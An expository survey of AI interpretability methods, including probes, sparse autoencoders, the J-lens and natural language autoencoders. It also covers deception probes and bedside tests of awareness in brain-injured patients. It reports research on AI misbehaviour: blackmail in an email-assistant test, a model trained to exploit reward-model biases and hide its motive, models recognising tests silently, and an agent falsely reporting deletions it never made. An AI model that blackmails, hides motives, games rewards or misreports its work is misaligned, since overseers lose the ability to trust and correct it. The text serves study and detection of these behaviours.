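One way to test whether a model uses a linguistic property is to remove the property and see what gets worse, a method Yanai Elazar and colleagues named amnesic probing in 2021. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, removed the directions it used, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could do better than guessing. They then measured how much worse the model predicted words, and compared this with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. A probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model depended on the property.

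Later researchers pointed out that such a removal has to be complete and selective. If the property remains in a nonlinear form, the model may still use it, and the property will look less important than it is. If the removal also erases something else, such as whether a word is a name, the property will look too important.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined which parts of a truth probe mattered. They gave Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct simple statements to label as true or false, along with an instruction to answer deceptively. The probe separated true from false statements almost perfectly. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features, each with its own direction. They ranked the features once by how closely their directions matched the probe's, and again by how much a tiny change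 in each feature would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features made the top 100 in both rankings, although chance would give fewer than one.

They then ablated sets of 16 features and counted how often the model's answer changed:

| Features removed | Answers changed | Shift in the probe's own score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
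| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest match to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest effect of a tiny change | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features that best matched the probe's direction changed the probe's score more than the features on both lists did, but they changed only half as many answers. One reason is that the match doesn't depend on how active a feature is. A feature with a match of 0.9 and an activation of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the probe's score, while one with a match of 0.3 and an activation of 5 adds 1.5. When the researchers also took activation into account, as in the top row, they found the most influential features with the probe.

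The paper's title therefore overstates its results. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the model used at least part of what the probe read. But the changes did not make the model more honest. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the 16 features on both lists, 86 of 800 answers changed from "True" to "False", only 4 changed the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features seem to affect how readily the model answers "True", which is related to truth but not the same. The study covers one layer of one model, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

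In other cases, editing a readable property has little or no visible effect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examined a model that never answered truthfully in a situation involving a rival, although the truth could still be read from its activations with perfect accuracy using a linear probe. Weak steering along the probe's direction produced no truthful answers in 1,000 trials, which puts the effect below 0.3 percentage points. In Qwen3 14B, editing the vectors that identified an organism's biological group rarely changed the model's answer.

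### Can an edit mislead?

An edit can push a network into a state it never enters on its own. Suppose two neurons always switch on and off together, so later layers only receive (0, 0) or (1, 1). When both are on, setting the second to zero produces (1, 0). Training never adjusted the later layers for this input, so their response may reveal little about how they normally work.

Researchers can reduce the risk by making small edits, patching in values from real inputs and checking that the output still makes sense. In the truth study, removing the features on both lists shortened the activation vector by only 5.7% on average, and the model always gave a valid answer. These checks would catch gross damage, but not subtler departures from normal. Li and colleagues ran a more demanding test, with another 1,000 edits that produced boards no legal game could reach. The average error was only 0.06.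 If the later layers had only learned responses to familiar positions, we would not expect the moves to fit an impossible board. But an impossible board can still produce normal activations, so this test answers only part of the objection.

In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues raised another objection, that an edit can change the output through a dormant pathway, one the network doesn't normally use. Suppose a vector has two entries. The first is −1 for cats and +1 for dogs, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read the second, but it is 0 for both animals. A researcher patches a cat's vector, (−1, 0), with a dog's, (1, 0), along the diagonal direction d = (0.71, 0.71). The difference between the two vectors is (2, 0), and its projection on d is about 1.4, so the patch adds (1, 1) and gives (0, 1). The second entry is now active and the output changes. This change is misleading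 evidence that the network used d to tell cats from dogs, because it used neither entry for that purpose.

In this example, patching one entry at a time would expose the problem, because neither patch alone changes the output. In 2024 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that Makelov's definition of an illusion was so broad that it would also rule out explanations everyone would accept. They attributed the illusions found in practice to the way the experiments were trained and evaluated. Both sides can be right, since a pathway that is dormant on one set of inputs may be active on another. A successful patch along a direction is more convincing if ablating the direction's parts also disrupts the behaviour on ordinary inputs.

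The broadest objection concerns causal abstraction, a general framework for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher writes down the algorithm, with variables such as "the two faces show the same expression", and chooses a map that links each variable to part of the network's activations. If changing a variable in the algorithm always gives the same output as making the matching change in the network, the algorithm counts as a description of what the network does.

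The result depends on which maps are allowed. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if the map can be any function. Roughly, this is because a layer's activations usually contain enough information to recover the input. A sufficiently powerful map can recover the input, run the algorithm itself, and then write in whatever activations lead to the required output. Similarly, a large image-recognition network used as a probe on raw pixels would do the recognition itself. Sutter and colleagues even found a perfect match between an algorithm and language models with random weights, which could not do the task.

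Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* defends this restriction by noting that nobody had yet found a nonlinearly encoded variable that a pretrained large language model uses. But researchers who try only linear maps are unlikely to find one, and small networks trained to repeat sequences do use nonlinear codes. Sutter and colleagues argue that without some assumption about how networks encode information, there is no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

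This objection has less force against the Othello result than Li and colleagues' use of a nonlinear probe might suggest. They trained the probe to predict the board, not to produce particular moves, so nothing guaranteed that the edits would lead to the right moves. Later edits used linear directions, so the map could contribute even less to the result. Where no such evidence exists, researchers can fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If the edits work equally well there, their success on the trained network is not evidence of what it has learned.

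## Reading activations without labels: dictionaries, lenses and written descriptions

A probe can find only the concepts that someone has chosen to look for. Researchers who suspect that a model recognises safety tests can label some examples and train a probe. But if nobody thinks to check whether the model mistakes an English speaker for a Russian, that information will go unnoticed in the activations. Several tools work without labels, though the more readable their output is, the harder it is to check. A sparse autoencoder splits an activation vector into features that researchers name afterwards, a lens turns the vector into a ranked list of words, and a natural language autoencoder writes a few paragraphs about it.

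### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to copy another network's activation vectors through a middle layer where few units are active at once. A common version computes

f = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU is the rectifier. The encoder (Wₑ and bₑ) turns the activation vector h into a much longer list of feature strengths, f. The decoder (W_d and b_d) adds up one direction per feature, weighted by those strengths, to give the copy ĥ. Training minimises

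|h − ĥ|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term measures the reconstruction error and the second penalizes activity, as in Olshausen and Field's program for photographs. If a network stores its features in superposition, the decoder's directions should come to match those features.

Even then, the copy can be poor. In the earlier example of three features that share two neurons, the rectified readings for two active features were only half the features' actual strength. An SAE that had learned exactly those directions would therefore copy h = (0.5, 0.87) as about (0.25, 0.43), with a squared error of a quarter of the squared length of h.

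The features that training produces have only numbers, so researchers name each one from the texts that activate it most or from the words that its decoder direction makes more likely. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) recommends using both, and including effects that pass through later layers, because features are still hard to describe reliably.

Enthusiasm for SAEs peaked in 2024, when Anthropic trained one with about 34 million features on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature was active for photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge and for mentions of it in several languages, much like a concept cell. When researchers fixed this feature's activation at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

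But the copies leave out a lot. OpenAI reported in the same year that when GPT-4 ran on activations rebuilt by an SAE with 16 million features, it predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. A classifier built on the features can't use anything that the copy omits. In March 2025 a team at Google DeepMind compared ways of detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Ordinary linear probes worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of request absent from the training data. Probes that used SAE features did clearly worse on those unfamiliar kinds. The team then made SAE research a lower priority.

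SAEs also split curved codes into separate directions. Two numbers can describe any point on a circle, but an SAE with one active feature at a time needs 20 evenly spaced features to keep the squared error below 2.5% of the vector's squared length. The resulting list doesn't show that these features form a circle. For weekdays, Engels and colleagues had to group related SAE features to see the ring.

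Some researchers have since returned to reading neurons, which needs no extra network. Others are still developing SAEs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a version that averages over a whole turn of a conversation.

### From the logit lens to the J-lens

In 2020 a blogger known as nostalgebraist took the output vectors that a language model uses to predict the next token and applied them to earlier layers, a method called the logit lens:

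softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here h is the residual stream at some layer, norm rescales it to a standard size, and the rows of W_U are the output vectors. The logit lens relies on a concept having the same direction in every layer. This is roughly true in a network's last layers, but much less so in earlier ones.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which adds a translation step:

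softmax(W_U norm(J h))

J is a matrix with one version for each layer:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

Each entry measures how much one number in the final layer's vector at position t′ changes when one number in this layer's vector at position t rises very slightly. The average covers every position t, every position t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 passages of ordinary text.

Suppose the residual stream has two entries, and the output vectors are (0, 1) for "dog" and (1, 0) for "bridge". In a middle layer, however, the model represents dogs with the first entry, and later layers move this information to the second. When h is (2, 0), the logit lens gives "bridge" a score of 2 and "dog" a score of 0. If J exchanges the two entries, J h is (0, 2), and the J-lens correctly puts "dog" first. (This leaves out the norm step.)

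Averaging matters because an activation's effect depends on the text. Strengthening the "France" activation makes "Paris" more likely after a question about capitals and "euro" more likely after one about money. Across many texts, the most consistent effect should be to make the model more likely to mention France itself.

Including later positions matters too. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic invited, gives the example of a text that mentions Michael Jordan. The model retrieves "basketball" as soon as it reads the name, although the word is unlikely to come next and may not be useful until several words later. In the paper's numerical tests, versions of the J-lens that used only the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens.

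An older method, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's final output from each layer. It does this better than the other two methods, which Gurnee and colleagues consider a drawback. For a question whose answer depends on the colour of Mars, the J-lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" at successive layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network, which hid the intermediate step.

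Every token has a J-lens vector, the direction that makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. There are more of these vectors than the activations have dimensions, so a combination of enough of them could match any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of positively weighted combinations of a small number of J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of an activation is the closest such combination. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in activations.

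### What the J-space does

Most of the tests swap two concepts in the activation vector. Suppose the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the activation vector is (3, 0.5, 2). The swap exchanges the first two numbers and leaves the third unchanged, giving (0.5, 3, 2).

To test whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could report its internal activity, Gurnee and colleagues asked it to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the J-lens just before the answer, and when they swapped it for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Some effect was to be expected, because the J-lens picks out directions by their influence on words. To test silent reasoning, they used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" appeared in the J-lens, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer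 from 8 to 6.

To find out whether other directions would have worked equally well, the researchers also obtained a vector for each concept without the J-lens, by averaging activations. They split it into its J-space part and the remainder, then swapped each separately. The first row of the table counts how often the new item reached the model's top five answers, and the second how often the new answer came first:

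| Test | Variation in J-space part | J-lens vectors swapped | J-space part swapped | Remainder swapped | Remainder swapped, J-space held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item | 6–7% | 88% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Two-step questions | 10–15% | 60% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The small J-space part produced most of the effect. The remainder worked mainly by causing later layers to write the concept back into the J-space, as the last column shows.

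Swaps of the intermediate concept, such as "spider", took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, such as "8", by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. If swapping "spider" had worked only because its vector contained a little of the answer "8", both swaps should have worked at the same depth. The invited review argues that these results are hard to explain unless the model stores intermediate steps and uses them. It also cites a sum, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, for which 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the J-lens one after another.

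The same replacement of "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But over 16 kinds of question, such swaps put the right new answer first in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at twice the strength. Most failures involved concepts that were already weak in the J-lens, particularly numbers.

The model also has some control over what enters the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in the J-lens. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared and then, in later layers, "seven". An instruction to ignore a concept made it appear less often than an instruction to think about it, but more often than no instruction. In another experiment, they told the model not to think of something, and "damn" appeared in 82% of trials, compared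 with 30% in the same model before it was trained as an assistant. The researchers cautiously suggest that this reflects self-monitoring, but they haven't shown that the word appears because the model fails to suppress the thought rather than because of the instruction itself.

Much of what the model does bypasses the J-space. After the model read a passage in Spanish, replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space made it name French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. *J-Space*, an explainer published on Hugging Face, interprets this as two routes for using the same fact, with the swap disrupting only one.

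Line length gives an even clearer contrast. The model needs the length of a line of text to decide where to break it, yet no numbers appeared in the J-lens while it did so, and swapping numbers didn't move the break. When the researchers asked the model for the length, numbers appeared, and a swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position, except those for words the model was about to output. In the heaviest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell to almost zero, while the model did about as well as before at classifying sentiment and answering multiple-choice questions. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results in its own output.

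One ablation used a well-known safety test in which a model working as an email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-lens early on. After the researchers removed such words from the J-space, the model stated that it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. In most runs it still refused, on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. The invited review warns that the ablation may simply have stopped the model from writing words like "test", which would itself change how its reasoning continued.

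### Where the J-lens falls short

The J-lens can name only concepts that fit in a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to combine. Some of its lists of tokens make no sense to anyone, and even a clear list doesn't show how the concepts are related, so "dog", "person" and "bite" could describe either one biting the other.

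In the first third of the network, the J-lens produces mostly noise. Either those layers contain nothing that the model could put into words, or the J-lens fails to read what they contain. *R-lens* suggests that the method causes at least some of the noise, since small changes to how the derivatives are calculated give clearer words in early layers.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, extended this in October with the J++ lens. They found that some text positions contribute very noisy derivatives to the average. The J++ lens therefore sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate J for each, and combines these matrices with learned weights that mostly serve to discard the bad clusters. The result is still one matrix per layer. In their preliminary tests, the J++ lens revealed intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens.

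How well the method works may also depend on the size of the model. *J-lens*, a report of a failed replication on GPT-2, found that the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested. This is partly expected, because the J-lens is not meant to predict the next word. A shortage of data is probably not the main reason, because the replication used 30 passages and then 150, while Gurnee and colleagues needed only 10 to beat the logit lens on Sonnet 4.5. GPT-2 may do too little silent reasoning for the J-lens to find much.

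### Is the J-space like conscious access?

According to global workspace theory, the brain runs many specialised processes at once without awareness. A person becomes conscious of something when it enters a small shared workspace that makes it available to all of these processes. "Conscious" here means available for report, reasoning and control. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether a system with such a workspace also feels anything.

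Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, assess the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They discussed the work with Anthropic's team while it was in progress. They accept the parallel for report, flexible use, selectivity and broadcasting (the spread of information to many processes). Later layers amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, and some parts of the network specialise in copying these vectors between text positions.

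Other parts of the parallel are weaker. In the brain, information enters the workspace suddenly, a process known in the theory as ignition. Dehaene and Naccache suggested that this needed testing, so Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors of two countries in varying proportions. In early layers the activations changed smoothly with the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the network they jumped from one country to the other. Dehaene and Naccache count this as progress but want more evidence that concepts compete for entry to the workspace.

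Capacity is harder to compare because several J-lens vectors can belong to one idea. About 25 vectors are active at a time, while people can hold three or four items in mind. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were in the J-space at any point, and one or two in any single layer.

Dehaene and Naccache also describe differences between brains and the model that further tests are unlikely to remove. Loops between brain regions sustain a thought over time, whereas information in a transformer passes through the layers once for each token. The model has no body, and a conversation leaves no lasting memory in its connections. They therefore doubt that it has any sense of being the same self over time. They think that once science has explained how conscious information is processed, nothing about felt experience will be left to explain. Many philosophers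 disagree, and the J-lens results can't settle that dispute.

### Turning activations into paragraphs

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces an SAE's list of features with ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model they want to study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector in place of a word and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the vector. Together they minimise

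L = average of |h − R(V(h))|²

where V is the verbaliser and R is the reconstructor. The researchers score the reconstructions by R², the share of variation explained.

Both copies first learn from another model's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. This gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. The verbaliser then generates different descriptions, and training reinforces those that lead to better reconstructions, which raises the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

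This objective does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code, for instance by hiding information in sentence order. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the text's ordinary meaning.

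They also checked the descriptions for information they knew an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation that could be inferred from the text. Scores improved during training, but sometimes only a little. On one classification test, the score of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. A model that could read the original text would probably do well on all these tests, so the tests are more useful for comparing NLAs than for showing that NLAs reveal something new.

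Descriptions often include invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA correctly identified the subject but also named a source that the text never mentions. Broad themes were more often right than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring positions were more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims were false.

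Readers can catch invented details about a text by checking the text itself, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way. The best support for those claims comes from other kinds of evidence, such as experiments that change the model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied Opus 4.6 as it wrote a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The NLA's description of the activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description, changing the rabbit to a mouse and adjusting related words, then converted the original and edited versions back into vectors. Adding the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

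### What the audit of Opus 4.6 found

Anthropic used NLAs to examine Opus 4.6 before releasing it. An early version sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one conversation that ended with a reply in Russian, the descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply, even before the user mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They later found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language.

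In the audit, the researchers also looked for signs that the model recognised tests without mentioning them. They took 50 random positions in the model's responses in each conversation and counted the conversation as "aware" if the description of at least one position referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions in coding counted as aware, although the model never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% in real conversations on Claude's website.

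Counting a conversation as aware when only one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test makes false alarms likely. If descriptions mentioned a test by mistake at one in 1,000 positions, about 5% of conversations would count as aware. The low figure for real conversations suggests that mistakes are rarer than that, at least for ordinary text. But test problems often look like exam questions, and a verbaliser might infer "this is a benchmark" from a problem's style even if the model being studied had not.

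Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore steered the model towards or away from representing the situation as a test, and the NLA's measure rose or fell accordingly. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to sound more like real requests, the measure fell or stayed the same for all of them, though some of the differences were small. This is fairly good evidence that the measure follows something in the model, but the percentages don't measure how often the model represents a situation as a test. In the blackmail test, the NLA found signs of awareness of being tested less often than the model openly expressed it, partly because 50 positions cover little of a long response.

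### An audit with a known answer

To measure how useful NLAs are, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could uncover a model's hidden motive. The model had been trained on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases in the systems that score AI answers during training. It then learned to exploit 47 of them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why. The agent succeeded only if it discovered that the model was exploiting known biases.

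When agents had no access to the training data, they succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, according to Anthropic. SAEs did not reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. When agents could search only the first stage of the training data, which contained the invented study, search worked well and the NLA added nothing. When they could search all the training data, they looked mainly in the later stages, and the NLA raised their success rate.

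The NLA in this test began as a copy of the model with the hidden motive, so it had also learned about the invented study. It might have mentioned the study because of that training rather than because of what was in the activation. Running the same verbaliser on activations from a model without the motive would help separate these explanations. The J-lens provides some independent support. At the start of responses by a model with the same kind of motive, Gurnee and colleagues found "reward" and "bias" among the top words, even for prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the motive.

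NLAs also take a lot of compute. Training one for Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors after the initial stage. Each description runs to about 500 tokens, so describing every position in a 10,000-token text would require generating about 5 million tokens. The J-lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer at each position.

### Asking the model

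Asking a model about its internal state is simpler than reading its activations, but its answer could be a guess based on the conversation. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models could report a concept he had inserted. He recorded the vector for a concept, such as text in capital letters, added it to the residual stream during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought and what it was about. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

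The model gave no false alarms in 100 trials, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%, and a report of an injection is good evidence that there was one. The absence of a report is only weak evidence that there wasn't. If half of all trials include an injection and the model misses 80% of those injections, 44% of the trials in which it reports nothing will still have included one (0.4 / 0.9).

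In the 2026 follow-up by Gurnee and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 named the injected concept in 54% of trials. The two figures are not comparable, because the researchers wrote the start of the model's answer, a claim that it had detected a thought. The model only had to name the thought and could not answer that there was none. Without any injection, its most likely answer was "elephant", a word that also ranked high in the J-lens while the model read the question. The result shows that the model can often name what is in its J-space, but the paper reports no false-alarm rate for this test, so we cannot conclude that the model can tell when something has been inserted.

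Attention heads move information between positions in the text. When the researchers disabled the 1% of heads that were best at copying J-space content, success fell from 54% to 9%. Disabling the same number of random heads did not reduce it. So the model's answer depends on access to its earlier activations, and guessing from the conversation can't fully explain it.

Naming a concept is easier than explaining a process. Dehaene and Naccache point to earlier work by Anthropic on how a model adds two numbers, where the model's description of its method had little to do with the method it used. The J-space would be a poor source for explaining how a model calculates, because many routine calculations never enter it.

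Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons for using an NLA instead of asking the model a follow-up question such as "Was that a test?". First, a model that rereads the whole conversation may pick up clues that it missed the first time, whereas the verbaliser receives only a single activation. Second, a deceptive model might lie, but training rewards the verbaliser only for descriptions that help reconstruct the activation. However, the verbaliser starts as a copy of the model it describes, so its descriptions may also lack information that the model cannot put into words.

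## Internal readings as working measurements

Scientists use probes and brain decoders to find out how a system works, but doctors and AI companies also want to base decisions on them. A doctor may want to know whether an unresponsive patient is aware, and a company may want to know whether someone is using its model to plan a cyberattack. Anyone who acts on a single reading needs to know how often such readings give false positives and false negatives.

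### What makes a good instrument

A bathroom scale is valid if its reading follows a person's weight and not, for example, how damp the floor is. It is reliable if stepping on it twice gives the same number, and calibrated if "70" means 70 kilograms. It is stable if all this stays true on a carpet or in a cold room. A scale that always shows two kilograms too many is reliable but badly calibrated. Researchers can test for the same properties in a probe or a brain decoder:

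| Property | Test for a probe | Test for a brain decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Try texts that separate the concept from its usual companions, such as harmless texts with alarming words | Change something that should not matter, such as the mask around a striped pattern |
| Reliability | Train it again from other random starting weights and compare the scores | Scan the same person twice and compare the results |
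| Calibration | Collect the inputs that score near 0.8 and check that about 80% are real cases | Do the same with the decoder's probabilities |
| Stability | Try longer texts, other languages and newer data | Try another day, another scanner or another patient |

Low reliability limits validity. If the errors are random, a reading's correlation with the true state can't exceed √r, where r is the correlation between two repeated readings. If r is 0.49, for example, the limit is 0.7. But a reliable reading can still be invalid, because a probe that responds to the word "emergency" instead of the state it is meant to measure will do so every time. Control tasks would not expose this fault, because they test whether a probe has memorised labels, not whether it relies on a misleading cue.

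Calibration depends on how common the cases are. Researchers usually train probes on equal numbers of cases and non-cases, but most things worth detecting are rare. If nothing else changes, the correction is

corrected odds = probe's odds × (odds of a case in use / odds of a case in training)

Suppose a probe trained on equal numbers of cases and non-cases gives a conversation a probability of 0.99, which is odds of 99 to 1. If only 1 conversation in 10,000 is a case, the corrected odds are 99 × (1/9,999), and the probability is about 1%.

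### Rare cases and false alarms

Detectors that only answer yes or no have the same problem. Suppose a detector catches 95% of deceptive conversations and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others, and 1 conversation in 10,000 is deceptive. A second check has the same error rates and looks only at the conversations that the first detector flags. Out of a million conversations:

| | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Alarms that are right |
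|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 999,900 | |
| First detector raises an alarm | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Second check agrees | 90 | 100 | 47% |

The second check raises the share of correct alarms about fiftyfold and misses only five more cases. But the calculation assumes the two checks make mistakes independently. If half of the first detector's false alarms also set off the second, about 5,000 false alarms remain and fewer than 2% of the alarms are right. Two probes trained on the same examples probably share many errors, so a better second check would be a person who compares what the model did against a log, who should share fewer errors with the first probe.

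### Awareness in patients who cannot respond

In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned a 23-year-old woman who had been in a car accident five months earlier. Doctors had diagnosed a vegetative state, in which a person is awake at times but shows no sign of awareness. The researchers asked her to imagine playing tennis for 30 seconds at a time, and at other times to imagine walking through the rooms of her home. The tennis request produced activity in an area involved in planning movement, and the home request produced activity in areas involved in navigation, much as in healthy volunteers.

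One objection was that the word "tennis" might trigger such activity automatically. Owen's team replied that an automatic response to a word would fade quickly, whereas the woman's activity lasted until they told her to rest. A 2010 study by Martin Monti and colleagues provided stronger evidence against this objection. Of 54 patients with severe disorders of consciousness, five could produce the two patterns on request. One of them then answered questions about his life, such as his father's name, by imagining tennis for "yes" and his home for "no". He answered five of six questions correctly, and the scan showed no clear response to the sixth. The cue to respond was the same whichever answer was correct, so it can't explain which pattern appeared. Guessing would get five out of five right about 3% of the time.

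EEG is cheaper and works at the bedside, but its results can depend on the statistical method. In 2011 Damian Cruse and colleagues reported that EEG detected responses to commands in 3 of 16 vegetative patients. Andrew Goldfine and colleagues reanalysed the data and argued that the three results were no longer significant after allowing for the similarity between neighbouring trials and for the number of tests.

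In the largest study so far, published in 2024, Yelena Bodien and colleagues at six centres tested 353 patients with fMRI, EEG or both. Of the 241 who showed no response to commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) responded in at least one of the recordings. The figure may not apply to all such patients, since these had survived long enough to reach specialised centres. Counting a response on either method also finds more aware patients but produces more false alarms. If two independent tests each give a false alarm 5% of the time, at least one of them will give a false alarm almost 10% of the time.

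The same study shows that a negative result is weak evidence that a patient is unaware. Of another 112 patients who could follow commands at the bedside, the tests detected only 43 (38%). A patient may fail the test because they are asleep, deaf, unable to understand the instruction or too tired to keep imagining tennis. Suppose a doctor thinks there is an even chance that a patient is aware, and a test detects 38% of aware patients and has a 5% false-alarm rate. A positive result raises the probability of awareness to 88%, but a negative one lowers it only to 39%.

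Doctors can't check these results against an independent measure of awareness, so later recovery is one of the best substitutes. In 2019 Jan Claassen and colleagues used EEG on 104 unresponsive patients, mostly within days of a brain injury, and detected responses to commands in 16 of them. A year later, 44% of the 16 could manage on their own for at least eight hours a day, compared with 14% of the others. This supports the test, although recovery also depends on the injury, and a patient can be aware and never recover. In 2025 Elizabeth Carroll, Claassen and colleagues linked both hidden responses and recovery to well-formed sleep spindles, which are short bursts of rhythmic brain activity during sleep. Measuring spindles requires no cooperation from the patient, so it should fail for somewhat different reasons than asking the patient to imagine playing tennis.

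### Probes for deception and high stakes

Researchers often summarise a detector by the area under its ROC curve (1 is perfect), the measure Quian Quiroga and colleagues used for human neurons. This can make a detector look better than it will be in use. The area covers every threshold, and those with fewer than 1% false alarms contribute at most 0.01 to the score. A detector that caught nothing at those thresholds could still score 0.99.

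McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on texts written by a language model and tested them on six other collections, most of them written by people. The best probes had an average area under the ROC curve above 0.91. But at a threshold with 1% false alarms, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%. The probe needed about a millionth as much computation as the language-model monitor, because the model being monitored had already computed the activations.

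The probe also reacted to misleading cues. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted "emergency". Jokes could lower the score of a serious request. The probe's probabilities were also poorly calibrated, so McKenzie and colleagues selected uncertain cases for a second opinion by their closeness to the median score rather than to 0.5. As few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved it considerably. GPT-4o supplied nearly all the labels, so the probe may reflect how GPT-4o classifies stakes, though people who labelled a sample mostly agreed with GPT-4o's labels.

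Deception probes have performed very well in some tests and very poorly in others. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained a linear probe to detect deception in Llama-3.3-70B. With the threshold set to give 1% false alarms on ordinary chat, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses. These error rates are roughly those in the million-conversation example, and the researchers did not consider them good enough for a robust defence.

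*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic cases. AI agents carried out everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, under pressures such as a limit on searches. A judge model then compared each agent's report to the user with a record of its actions. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of searches and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every email thread it was supposed to. Probes trained on the judge's labels reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.979, but they caught only 18.9% of deceptive runs at a 1% false-alarm rate and 56.8% at a 2% rate. If 1 run in 10,000 were deceptive, only about 0.2% of the alarms at the 1% rate would be correct.

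Zhang and colleagues ran the agents' transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probes on its activations rather than the agents' own. The result therefore shows how well GLM-4.7-Flash's activations reveal that another model's report is misleading. It can't show whether the agents had any inner state that corresponds to deceiving someone.

### Probes in use at Google

Google runs probes on Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because someone who wants to fix a security hole may ask almost the same question as someone who wants to exploit it. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes trained on short requests often failed on long ones.

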